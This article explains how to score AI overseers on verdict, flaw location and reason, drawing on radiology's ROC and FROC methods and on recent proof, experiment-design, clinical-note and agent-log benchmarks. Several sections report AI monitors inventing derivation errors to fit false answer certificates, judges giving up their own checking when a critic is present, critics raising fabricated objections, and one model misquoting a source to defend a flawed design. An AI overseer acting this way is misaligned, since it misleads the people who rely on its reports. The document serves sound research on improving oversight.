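# Scoring AI overseers on finding the flaw, not only on flagging the output

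## Verdict, location and reason

An AI overseer is an AI system that examines work done by another system or by a person, such as a mathematical proof, a change to a computer program, a scientific paper, a clinical note or the log of what an AI agent did on a task. Researchers call overseers critics, verifiers or monitors, depending on the job. To measure how good an overseer is, a tester shows it a set of these items, some with a flaw that the tester already knows about and some clean, and compares its answers with the truth. Radiologists have tested human readers of medical images in much the same way since the 1960s, and they worked out long ago how to score a reader who looks in the wrong place.

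Suppose a twelve-step proof has one error, in step 7, where the writer divides both sides of an equation by a quantity that may be zero. A critic rejects the proof but objects to step 3, on the grounds that the inequality used there holds only for positive numbers. Step 2 has already established that the numbers are positive, so step 3 is sound, and the critic never mentions step 7. If the score depends only on whether the critic accepts or rejects the proof, this counts as a success because the proof was flawed.

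The critic's answer has three parts, each of which can be right or wrong. The verdict is the critic's judgment of the whole item. The location is the place or claim the critic reports as flawed. The reason is the critic's explanation of what is wrong there. In this example, only the verdict is right. A critic could also point to step 7 but report a sign error that does not exist, which gets the location right and the reason wrong.

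Tests of AI systems have treated verdict, location and reason separately for some years. Annotators for *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark built on school mathematics problems, recorded whether each solution was correct, which step went wrong first, and what the error was. A solution with a wrong final answer automatically counted as incorrect. When the final answer was right, annotators still had to read every step, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

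### Who needs which part

A gate only accepts or rejects work, so it needs only a verdict. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated proving in theoretical computer science, uses such a gate. Three separately sampled runs of GPT-5.5 each receive the problem and the finished proof, and the gate accepts the proof if at least two vote PASS. A vote to fail a bad proof counts the same whether the voter found the real error in step 7 or imagined one in step 3. The verifier used during the proof search, by contrast, is instructed to quote the invalid step or give its exact location, and to explain why the step is invalid.

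Whoever repairs the work needs to know where the flaw is. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of many AI agents for long research problems in mathematics, the final review ties each defect to the section or claim where it arises. If one section relies wrongly on another, the review identifies both. A revision may then replace the body of a section without changing the overall strategy, so if the review identifies the wrong section, the system can end up rewriting sound mathematics and leaving the error in place.

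Direct evidence shows that knowing where a mistake is helps a model fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing mistakes separately. The language models of the time generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in unambiguous cases. When the researchers gave the model the true location and let it go back and try again from there, results improved on all five reasoning tasks. Knowing the location can also help students correct their work, and *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gives feedback to students as one reason to test whether models can pinpoint an error.

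A human who checks the overseer's report needs the reason for each finding so they can test it. The economist's protocol in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) treats every finding from its verifier, OpenAI's Codex, as a lead for a person to sort. Some leads are recognizable false alarms, in which the objection rests on a different convention from the author's or requires more generality than the result needs. A person can dismiss these quickly if the report includes the reason. If it includes only "step 3 is wrong", the person has to check step 3 from scratch and is left wondering what they missed.

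Grading a verifier's reason for rejecting a proof requires more than the number of the step that fails. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts marked the first fatal error in each proof, listed lesser errors that a later repair could fix, and wrote a comment on the mathematics. The comment is used to judge whether a model verifier found the correct issue or only guessed correctly that there was one.

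### Scoring the verdict: the ROC curve

An overseer's yes-or-no verdict depends partly on how cautious it is. An overseer that rejects everything catches every flaw but is useless. Testers therefore often ask for a numerical rating of how suspicious each item looks and choose a threshold afterwards. Any item rated at or above the threshold counts as flagged. Performance is then described by sensitivity, the share of flawed items that the overseer flags, and the false-positive fraction, the share of clean items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either fraction but cannot reduce it.

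Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, work through a small example. A single reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). In truth 51 were abnormal and 58 normal. Their counts give these results at each threshold:

| Images flagged | Abnormal images flagged (of 51) | Sensitivity | Normal images flagged (of 58) | False-positive fraction |
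|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 5 | 33 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 44 | 0.86 | 13 | 0.22 |
| Rated 3 to 5 | 46 | 0.90 | 19 | 0.33 |
| Rated 2 to 5 | 48 | 0.94 | 25 | 0.43 |

Moving from the first row to the second catches eleven more abnormal images and adds eleven false alarms. Moving from the third to the fourth catches two more and adds six false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive fraction on the horizontal axis. It joins the four points and extends to the two corners where the reader flags nothing and where the reader flags everything. A reader who guesses moves along the diagonal between those corners, because guessing flags flawed and clean items at the same rate. An overseer that answers only pass or fail gives a single point, which is not enough to draw a curve.

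The area under the curve, or AUC, squeezes all this into one number. It is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for a guesser, and it has a plain meaning. Draw one flawed item and one clean item at random. The AUC is the chance that the flawed one has the higher rating, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(flawed rated above clean) + ½ P(equal ratings)

The CT data allow 51 × 58 = 2,958 such pairs. The abnormal image has the higher rating in 2,487 of them and the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half, the area is (2,487 + 155) / 2,958, or 0.893. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004) points out that two tests can have equal areas but different curves, so that one is better when false alarms must be rare and the other is better when misses must be rare.

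The calculation does not use location in the image. If the reader had been looking at harmless tissue in all 33 abnormal images rated 5, the table, the curve and the area would be the same. Likewise, a critic could blame step 1 of every proof and have the same AUC.

### Tones in noise, holes in Teflon

Location scoring began in hearing research. In *Operating Characteristics, Signal Detectability and the Method of Free Response*, Egan, Greenberg and Schulman (1961) played listeners two-minute stretches of noise in which a weak tone sounded several times at random moments. The listeners did not know when the tones would come or how many there would be, and they pressed a single key each time they thought they heard one. From one series to the next, the experimenters asked for stricter or laxer standards, which amounts to moving the threshold. They had difficulty dividing the presses into hits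 and false alarms, because nothing about a press shows whether a tone caused it. A critic reading a long agent log is in much the same position as the listeners, since it is not told how many flaws there are, if any, or where.

Phil Bunch and colleagues brought free response to medical imaging in the 1970s, using artificial lesions. Chakraborty's chapter *The FROC paradigm* describes the experiment in detail and recommends it as a template. Bunch's team drilled 10 to 20 small holes at random positions in each of ten Teflon sheets, 5 cm square and 1.6 mm thick. They placed a 5 cm block of clear plastic on top of each sheet to lower the contrast. A task that was too easy or too hard would have told them little, so they chose an X-ray exposure at which observers would find only about half the holes, even when marking their faintest suspicions. They took six radiographs, each showing four sheets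 side by side, and kept one for training. Between exposures they turned, flipped or replaced the sheets so that nobody could learn the pattern.

The observers were told that a sheet might contain 0 to 30 holes. They marked the holes with a felt-tip pen on a transparent overlay and rated each mark from 1 to 4. Bunch then compared the marks with separate radiographs that showed the holes clearly. A mark within about 1 mm of a hole counted as a hit, and any other counted as a false mark. The team saw no need to define the distance more strictly. Radiologists now call the two kinds of mark "lesion localization" and "non-lesion localization".

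Bunch's group also listed what goes wrong when testers apply the ROC method to a search. In the best-known case, which Chakraborty retells in *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* (2013), the radiologist overlooks the cancer in an image and reports a piece of normal tissue instead. In ROC scoring, these two mistakes cancel and the image counts as a true positive. Radiologists call this being "right for the wrong reason". According to *Counterpoint to Performance Assessment of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm*, the cancer goes on growing and the biopsy needle goes into the wrong place.

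Radiologists use "wrong reason" to mean a wrong location, because location and reason can hardly be separated on an X-ray. They can be separated in a proof, so the phrase needs some care when applied to AI.

ROC scoring also makes it harder to tell expert readers from novices, because it counts true positives the same whether the reader marked the right location or the wrong one. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a revised version of the chapter, notes that one would expect those with the right location to come mostly from experts and those with the wrong location mostly from non-experts.

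### Four ways to ask the question

How much a test can reveal depends on what the overseer has to write down. Radiology has four established response formats, each named after its style of analysis.

| Format | What it collects | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| ROC | One rating for the whole item | Every location, and the number of flaws |
| LROC (localization ROC) | One rating for the whole item and one location, compulsory even if nothing looks wrong | Every suspicion except the strongest |
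| FROC (free-response ROC) | Any number of marks, including none, each with its own rating | Suspicions too weak to report |
| ROI (region of interest) | One rating for each region that the tester has drawn beforehand | The exact place, and the number of flaws, within a region |

A critic might strongly suspect step 3 of the twelve-step proof and faintly doubt step 7, where the error is. In the ROC format it rates the proof 5 out of 5, which looks like an excellent result. In the LROC format it gives the same 5 but has to name step 3, which is a miss. In the FROC format it can report step 3 with a rating of 4 and step 7 with a rating of 1, which gives the tester one false mark and one hit. For the ROI format the tester might cut the proof into four blocks of three steps, and the critic would rate the first block high and the third block, which contains step 7, a little above the other two.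 The critic's suspicions are the same in all four cases, but only the last two formats record its doubt about step 7.

More detail is not always worth collecting. A single rating loses no information when the problem has no specific location, as in Chakraborty's example of diffuse interstitial lung disease, which spreads through the lung tissue. Location also adds nothing when there is only one place to look, so *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* uses ROC analysis when the lesion can be only at a single known point and LROC analysis when the observer must search for it.

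The lowest rating on the free-response scale is easy to misread, which matters for anyone writing instructions to a model. The scale runs from 1 to 4, while the ROC scale runs from 1 to 5, because free-response readers leave an image they find clean unmarked. A 1 means "just possibly a lesion", but some users have taken it to mean "definitely not a lesion". *The FROC paradigm* points out that a reader who followed this logic would have to cover the whole image with 1s. A critic with the same misunderstanding would have to list every sound step in the proof.

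None of the four formats has a field for the reason. A cross on a film comes without an argument, but a critic usually gives one with its mark. A tester who uses the free-response format for proofs or code must therefore also decide whether marking step 7 and giving a sign error as the reason counts as a hit.

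## Deciding whether the verdict alone is enough

Scoring the location or the reason takes more work than scoring the verdict, because someone has to find the flaw in every flawed test item beforehand and compare the overseer's report with it afterwards. The extra work is worthwhile only if right verdicts often come with wrong reasons. In 2026, researchers working on proofs, experiment designs and clinical notes checked this by looking at both the verdict and the location or reason in the same answers, and their results differ a good deal.

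### Proofs rejected for the wrong reason

VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests verifiers, contains 888 proofs written by language models. A verifier reads the problem and the proof, decides whether the proof is valid, and explains why. Each answer gets a rough score based only on the verdict and a stricter score, for which a language model compares the explanation with experts' notes on the same proof.

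One proof in the set argues that, of all smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. In step 9, the writer finds the only curve that could be a minimum and declares it the minimum without first showing that a minimum exists, so the proof is invalid. Step 5 also mixes up two sign conventions, but that takes only one line to fix. A verifier that rejects the proof because of step 5 reaches the right verdict and finds a real error, but a writer who fixed only that error would still have an invalid proof.

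Across eleven model configurations, accuracy on invalid proofs falls by 12.3 points on average once the explanation counts. Accuracy on valid proofs barely changes, because a valid proof has no error to name. Four of the verifiers show how uneven the fall is:

| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Score once the reason counts | Average credit per correct rejection | Correct rejections that named a real flaw, at least |
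|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 0.79 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 0.92 | 85% |

In the last two columns, dividing GPT-5.5-xhigh's 55.1 by its 73.3 gives about 0.75, which is the average credit per correct rejection, not the share of correct rejections that found the flaw. The stricter score gives partial credit. A rejection earns 1 if it names every error that matters, 0.75 if it names the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few minor false ones, and 0.5 if the verdict is right but the explanation matches the experts' notes poorly. Only a wrong verdict earns 0, so a verifier that rejects a bad proof for an entirely imaginary reason still gets half the credit.

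The average still puts limits on the share. Let *p* be the share of correct rejections that earned only 0.5. If all the others earned full credit, then

0.5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.75, so *p* = 0.5

If all the others earned 0.75, *p* is close to zero. So between half and nearly all of GPT-5.5-xhigh's correct rejections named a real flaw. Out of 100 invalid proofs, it rejects 73 and names a real flaw in between 37 and 73 of them. Knowing how many answers earned each level of credit would give the exact number. GPT-5.5-high, the same model at a lower reasoning setting, has an average credit of 0.73, so at least 9% of its correct rejections must have had a poor explanation.

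Whether the verdict alone is enough matters when choosing between verifiers. On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5-xhigh catches almost twice as many invalid proofs as Claude Opus 4.8. Opus names a real flaw in at least 85% of its correct rejections, or between 32 and 38 of every 100 invalid proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh does so in at least 37 of every 100. Its lead in finding flaws could therefore be as large as its lead in verdicts, or close to nothing.

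The overall ranking also changes, though only slightly. *AdvancedMathBench* combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs into a harmonic mean. When only verdicts count, GPT-5.5-xhigh leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 76.0 to 74.1. When explanations count too, that lead disappears and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is ahead by 65.1 to 64.9, a gap too small to name a winner.

GPT-5.5-xhigh's errors on valid proofs suggest how it sometimes rejects an invalid proof without finding the real flaw. It rejected 95 valid proofs in the analysis, 94 of them because it was too strict and treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as serious errors. If it rejected an invalid proof for one of these reasons, a score based only on the verdict would still count the rejection as correct.

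### Two designs side by side

Models' reasons look much better when the test is a comparison. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,858 pairs of experiment designs, each made of a design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one planted flaw. The models had to choose the sounder design, and saw each pair twice, once in each order.

Many models changed their answer when the order of the designs changed. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original design in both orders in 43% of pairs and in only one order in another 47%. A model that always chose the design it read first would also be right in exactly one order for every pair, so the 47% looks like luck.

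To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 audit the rationale behind the right choice for each pair where a model was right in exactly one order, comparing it with a description of the planted flaw. A rationale passed only if it identified the altered element, how the edit changed it and why the change undermined the experiment. Haiku 4.5's rationales passed in 426 of 563 cases (75.7%) and Opus 4.6's in 801 of 871 (92.0%). Across all 19 models, 85.5% of 8,781 rationales passed. Nearly all the others identified the right element but gave a different reason for objecting to it, and only eight found no flaw at all.

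The models pointed to the right place 99.9% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone can find the edit by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about experiments. A typical design in the set is about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changes 2% of it, or about 20 words. The models still have to judge which version is worse and why. Ebadian and colleagues call localization "largely irrelevant" in this format.

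In practice, a critic rarely has a clean copy to compare with. When the researchers asked models to rate each design alone from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original got the higher rating, accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower than in side-by-side comparisons. The best model, Opus 5, reached 68.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The two formats also agreed only weakly on which pairs a model could solve (correlations of 0.17 to 0.26). The audit covers only side-by-side choices, so its 85.5% figure is a poor guide to how often a critic reading a single proposal will have the right reason.

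The audit also showed that Opus 4.6 could explain exactly what was wrong with the flawed design in 92% of its half-successes, but chose that design when the order changed. In one of the paper's examples, the flawed design left failures out of a win-rate calculation. A model noticed the exclusion in both orders, but called it a red flag in one and a perfect solution in the other.

### Clinical notes that differ by one sentence

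The gap between finding a place and judging whether it is wrong is much wider in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* by Zhang and Beheshti (2026). They tested 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes come in pairs that differ by one sentence. One note might name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection, while the other names the right one. Unlike in *Tampered ML*, the model reads each note by itself. It quotes any text it considers wrong and answers yes or no to whether the note contains an error.

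A model can flag both notes in a pair, neither, only the flawed one or only the corrected one. The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which it flags the flawed note and clears the corrected one. Tossing a fair coin for each note would give a rate of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, scored 28.0%.

A model with medical knowledge can still do worse than a coin flip. If it doesn't respond to the one sentence that differs between the two notes, it gives both the same answer and fails every pair. Flipping a coin separately for each note will sometimes produce different answers, so it can get some pairs right.

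These models are fairly small, and stronger ones do better. On one of the English sets, GPT-5 mini, a commercial model from 2025, had a both-correct rate of 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model.

Zhang and Beheshti then examined what a model had quoted when it flagged both notes in a pair. On that English set, the quotation from the flawed note matched the erroneous sentence in 69% of cases on average, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. The match rate was 87% on the other English set, 70% on the Chinese set and 42% on the Japanese set.

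In 38% of these double-flagged pairs, however, the model also quoted the corresponding sentence in the corrected note, even though that sentence had no error. It had apparently learned which sentence is likely to matter, such as the one that states the diagnosis, and flagged it whether or not it was wrong. A test with only flawed notes would have counted all of these pairs as hits. A location score therefore needs clean items as much as a verdict score does.

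### How F1 rewards the habit of flagging

The clinical models that flagged almost everything often looked good on a standard measure. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that really are flawed, and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. It can also be written as

F1 = 2 × (flawed items flagged) / (all items flagged + all flawed items)

Suppose the model flags both notes of a pair it had previously left alone, one flawed and one clean. The top and bottom of the F1 fraction each grow by 2, which brings any fraction below 1 closer to 1. F1 therefore rises even though the model still cannot tell the two notes apart.

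Here is the effect on an invented set of 100 pairs:

| Overseer | Flawed notes flagged | Clean notes flagged | F1 | Highest possible both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Flags nearly everything | 90 | 90 | 0.64 | 10% |
| Flags selectively | 60 | 30 | 0.63 | 60% |

The last column follows from a limit on the both-correct rate. An overseer gets a pair right only if it flags the flawed note and clears the clean one, so this rate can't exceed the smaller of its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of clean items it clears). The selective overseer has the lowest F1 of the three, but it is the only one that separates flawed notes from clean ones.

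The real models show the same reversal. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of flawed notes but cleared only 7.2% of clean ones, and its both-correct rate averaged 4.6%. On the English set with the 69% figure, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) had the three lowest both-correct rates, so a hospital choosing by F1 would have picked the models worst at telling flawed notes from clean ones.

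### Deference and invented objections

An overseer can also take its verdict from someone else and then supply a reason that fits it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through a faulty step. Eight monitor models, including one of the three solution writers (Gemini 3.1 Pro), had to say whether each solution contained an error and, if so, which step went wrong first.

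When the monitors also received the correct final answer, their balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, with an uncertainty range from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. With only 24 solutions, this is weak evidence that having the answer made the monitors worse at finding faulty steps, but there is no sign that it made them better at checking the physics.

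The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false certificates. For solutions with a wrong answer, they certified that answer as correct. Flagging fell 66 points below its level with the true certificate and 39 points below its level when the monitors had no answer to go by. For 50 sound solutions, they certified a wrong answer as correct, and flagging rose by 58 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the derivation even though the derivation was sound. It had invented an error to explain the mismatch that the false certificate created.

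When the certificate is true and the answer is wrong, a monitor like this gets the verdict right no matter which step it blames. If testers provide reference answers and score only verdicts, they may be measuring little more than whether the monitor can compare two answers.

Deference to another model can be just as hard to see in the verdict score. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts to see whether the judge had checked the solution itself, such as by tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. When gpt-oss-20B judged programs after hearing only the proposer, it had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts, compared with 31% when a critic also took part.

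The judge's verdict score rose by only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. A reader who saw only that score would conclude that adding the critic made no difference, and would miss that the judge had largely stopped checking. A single AI reviewer produced the percentages and no human checked them, so their exact values are uncertain, but the fall is too large for a few mislabelled transcripts to explain. In the three pairings where the critic improved the verdicts, judges working with a critic still did their own checking in at least 91% of correct verdicts.

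The critics also invented objections. On grid puzzles they objected to a correct solution in only 0.8% to 1.7% of their decisions, but on programs the range was 3.0% to 10.7%. About a third of the program objections from the weakest critic, Qwen3.5-35B, were to correct programs. One critic from a stronger pairing traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updated a counter, and reported a mismatch. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. These figures leave out invented objections to programs that were wrong for some other reason, because those objections count as successes.

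Some overseers reach the right verdict by checking only part of the work. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) noticed that tests of scientific claims usually put the error in the most prominent part of the claim, so a model that checks only that part reaches the same verdicts as one that checks everything. They wrote new false claims with a true prominent part and the error elsewhere, for example in how two trends in a chart relate to each other. All eight commercial models did worse on these. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rejection rate for false claims about charts fell from 87.3% to 60.6%.

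### When a verdict score is enough

A verdict score is enough if the verdict is the only output anyone uses. This is true of simple gates and of systems that discard each rejected proof and write a new one from scratch, without seeing the objection. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 26.7% of invalid proofs and 78.9% of valid ones, so if half of all drafts are invalid, about 25% of the proofs it accepts will be invalid. Calculating this doesn't require the verifier's reasons. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes verifiers that give one judgment on a whole solution as a strong baseline for deciding whether to accept it, but one whose limits appear when someone needs to know where the error is.

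Even for a gate like this, the test has to include clean items, and the tester should report sensitivity together with the false-positive fraction. An overseer that invents objections will invent some against clean work, where they count as false positives. The overseer should also have the same information in the test as in use, and face the same kinds of flaws. The physics monitors, for example, would have done worse in use than in the test if they had been tested with an answer key and then used without one.

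The verdict score can mislead when someone acts on the objection itself. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits the work between a component that proposes specific errors and a validator that checks each one, on the grounds that checking one named error is easier than judging a whole solution. If the only objection to the twelve-step proof is the false one about step 3, a good validator dismisses it and the error in step 7 gets through, even though it was correct to reject the proof. The same happens when a person checks the objections.

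| What happens after a rejection | What to score |
|---|---|
| The system discards the item, or redoes it without seeing the objection | Verdict |
| The writer repairs the item using the objection | Verdict and location, plus the reason if the repair depends on it |
| A person or a second model checks the objection | Verdict, location and reason |
| Developers train the overseer on its score, or take the score as proof that it can check this kind of work | Verdict, location and reason |

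If it is unclear which row applies, a small audit is an easy way to start. The auditor takes a sample of single items that the overseer correctly rejected and compares each reason it gave with the known flaw, as Ebadian and colleagues did for their pairs. If nearly all the reasons match, the verdict score is a reasonable substitute for a full location test on items of that kind. The audit requires items with known flaws. *DATUM* (2026), a paper on a system for trustworthy spatial reasoning, created them by planting an error in each of 283 correct pieces of reasoning.

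## Building a test set with known flaws

To score locations or reasons, a tester needs items whose flaws are known. The tester can plant a flaw in sound work, as Bunch did with a drill, or collect work in which someone has already found a real mistake.

A tester who plants a flaw knows exactly where it is and can make as many as the test requires. But the edit may leave traces, such as a change of style or a broken pattern in the data, which an overseer can detect without understanding the work. Natural flaws are realistic, but labelling them takes expert time, and the labels are usually incomplete because someone who finds one error in a paper may have missed others.

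### Planting a flaw in an experiment

*Tampered ML*, the set of paired experiment designs, shows how much checking it takes to plant flaws well. Ebadian and colleagues used 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had chosen for talks or spotlights. For each experiment, a model listed the setup, data, metrics and controls, and marked anything the paper left out as unspecified instead of guessing. It then turned the list into a proposal. Further model calls checked the list against the paper and the proposal against the list.

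Claude Opus 4.6 planted each flaw in two steps. It first planned a flaw in one choice on the list, such as tuning one method more than its rival, and then edited the proposal to match the plan. Planning first helps ensure that the edit changes the method and not just the wording. The edits were small, and none changed as much as 10% of the text. Each edited proposal then had to pass four gates:

| Question at the gate | What it screens out |
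|---|---|
| Does the edited detail really differ from the paper? | Edits that happen to match another version of the experiment |
| Would the edit change the experiment that someone runs? | Mere rewording |
| Can a reader detect the flaw without the source paper? | Flaws that nobody could find from the proposal |
| Is the text free of comments or odd wording that give the edit away? | Traces of the planting |

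A pair that failed a gate got one repair or retry before the researchers discarded it.

Language models ran all the gates, and Opus 4.6 did much of this work in addition to planting the flaws, so the researchers had people check a sample. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair. Each reviewer chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the planted flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. When reviewers rejected a pair, they mostly agreed that the edit changed the experiment but considered the change a reasonable alternative or a trade-off.

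| Strong models (of three) that solved the pair | Pairs in the test set | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 52 (66%) |
| One | 229 | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| Three | 963 | 41 | 38 (93%) |

Reviewers judged 166 of the 210 pairs valid, or 79%, but the sample deliberately contained too many hard pairs. Weighting each row by its size in the test set gives a better estimate:

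(290 × 52/79 + 229 × 32/43 + 376 × 44/47 + 963 × 38/41) / 1,858 = 0.86

The 95% interval runs from 81% to 91%. The estimate is a little indirect because 82 of the reviewed pairs came from outside the test set.

A third of the reviewed pairs that all three models missed were invalid, so some of the models' apparent failures are errors in the answer key. Anyone who studies the hardest items should have a person check them first.

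### What a difficulty filter does to the score

Ebadian and colleagues also dropped pairs that a panel of models already solved in both orders. This stops easy items from filling the test, but it means that an overseer's score no longer estimates how often it catches flaws of this kind. Suppose planting flaws yields 1,000 pairs and the filter removes 600. An overseer that can solve 560 of the removed pairs and 240 of the remaining 400 would score 80% on the full set but 60% on the filtered one.

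Filtering can also raise the share of bad labels. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 planted flaws aren't real flaws. If the filter leaves 400 items but removes only 10 of the bad ones, their share rises from 5% to 10%. The human review suggests this is a real risk, since pairs that strong models missed were less often valid. The filter also lowers scores most for models that resemble the panel, because it removes the items those models are good at. A tester who keeps the removed items can report scores on both the full and filtered sets.

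### Flaws that experts or authors have confirmed

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put much more expert work into each item. Some of the flaws in their five datasets are planted and others are natural. For one dataset, a model drafted misleading solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts, most with PhDs, tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts.

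The medical dataset uses GPT-4's answers to exam questions, most of them wrong, so its errors occurred naturally. Two clinicians answered each question themselves and explained what was wrong with the model's answer, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician chose the official answer, which meant the clinicians, the answer key or both could be wrong.

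For another dataset, CELS, experts judged every sentence of 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In surgery and Lojban, a sentence counted as flawed if both reviewers objected to it, correct if neither did, and ambiguous if only one did. Law had three reviewers, and a sentence counted as flawed if two objected. The researchers left the 890 ambiguous sentences, 18% of the total 4,843, out of the scoring.

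*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark that uses real errors in scientific manuscripts. Each error is backed by strong evidence, either an author's acknowledgment or a retraction notice. But the set is fairly small and contains only errors that someone has already found.

SPOT's overall score is also a poor measure of proof checking, because many of its errors involve images, such as duplicated figures. For this reason, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) uses only equation and proof errors from mathematics and computer science papers. The best earlier result on these errors was 21.1%, while a single call to a newer model caught more than half. The score depends only on whether a report contains the known error, so adding fifty false objections to the report would not lower it.

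### Testing whether the planting left a trace

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, set five tests for planted faults and published their own data's results. They planted two kinds of fault in logs of real agent runs: a step either relies on an outdated version of some information or loses the information it was based on. In the first version, they edited the recorded links between steps. In the second, they changed a value in the log and rebuilt the links from it.

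| Test | Edited links | Edited values |
|---|---|---|
| The fault matches a documented way in which agents fail | Passed | Undetermined |
| No simple rule based on how the data were built finds the fault | Failed | Undetermined |
| Runs with a planted fault resemble clean runs overall | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| The label comes from the planting, not from a detector | Passed | Passed |
| People confirm that the fault is real | Not met | Not met |

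The edited links failed because the clean logs were too regular. Every event on a file was linked to the previous event on that file, and both kinds of planting broke this pattern. A script that looked only for broken links found all 188 planted faults and flagged none of the 188 clean twins. An overseer could do the same without knowing anything about how agents fail, so Zhao and colleagues do not count scores on either version as evidence of auditing skill.

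While checking the edited values, they also found a bug in their own scoring program. It had removed the true location from the list of possible answers, so every method scored zero. They noticed because one method, a checker programmed to recognize the planted fault, should have scored close to 100%. A checker like this is an easy safeguard to add to any test set.

The clearest leak was in a different part of *CatchBench*, where the auditor reads the list of tools an agent has permission to use and flags those its task doesn't need. In one of the six sources, the program that built the lists always put the needed tool first. A rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest, without using the task or the tool names, found all 510 excess permissions in 340 lists with no false alarms.

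On two other sources, the same rule had F1 scores of only 0.45 and 0.11. An AI judge scored 0.99 on the leaky source, compared with 0.36 to 0.74 on the three sources that models had labeled. The judge may have reached 0.99 by reasoning, but the score isn't evidence of that, because the order alone reveals the answer. Shuffling each list, as the team did for a source it wrote itself, removes this particular clue.

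A model can also have an unfair advantage if it helped write the answer key. In the three sources with model-made labels, a tool counted as excess only if two models both flagged it, so both were guaranteed perfect recall. Their F1 scores were 0.82 and 0.96, against 0.70 for a model that took no part in the labelling.

Shuffling does not help if the model remembers the original paper. In *Tampered ML*, models sometimes relied on what they thought they knew about the source paper, and one misquoted it to defend the flawed design. Using unpublished or very recent work reduces this risk.

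### First error, every error or fatal error

Many flawed items contain more than one error, so the tester has to decide which ones go into the answer key. Including only the first error takes the least work, because the annotator can stop reading there and doesn't have to decide whether a later step is wrong in its own right or only because it builds on the earlier mistake.

Recchia and colleagues used first-error labels for their science and theorem problems. They asked the experts who worked on the flawed science solutions to give each one a clear first error, but its location was still open to dispute. When o3-mini was shown the correct and flawed solutions side by side and told which was which, it chose the labelled first error in 92.6% of the theorem problems but only 73.8% of the science questions. The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (2026) reports 90.5% and 78.5% for o3, a stronger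 model. Some mismatches may be the models' mistakes, but the researchers also see them as a sign that the first error is often ambiguous.

The first error may also be trivial. *AdvancedMathBench* rejects first-error labels because proofs written by models often contain a small slip before the step that fails. In the proof about the circle, a first-error key would point to the mixed-up sign conventions in step 5. A verifier that noticed only that slip would get full credit, while one that named only the fatal gap in step 9 would get none. The benchmark's experts therefore read the whole proof and mark fatal and recoverable errors separately.

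Whether an error is fatal depends on how people will use the work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* notes that an error acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in production. Annotators therefore need a written rule for judging severity before they start.

| Label | What the annotator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
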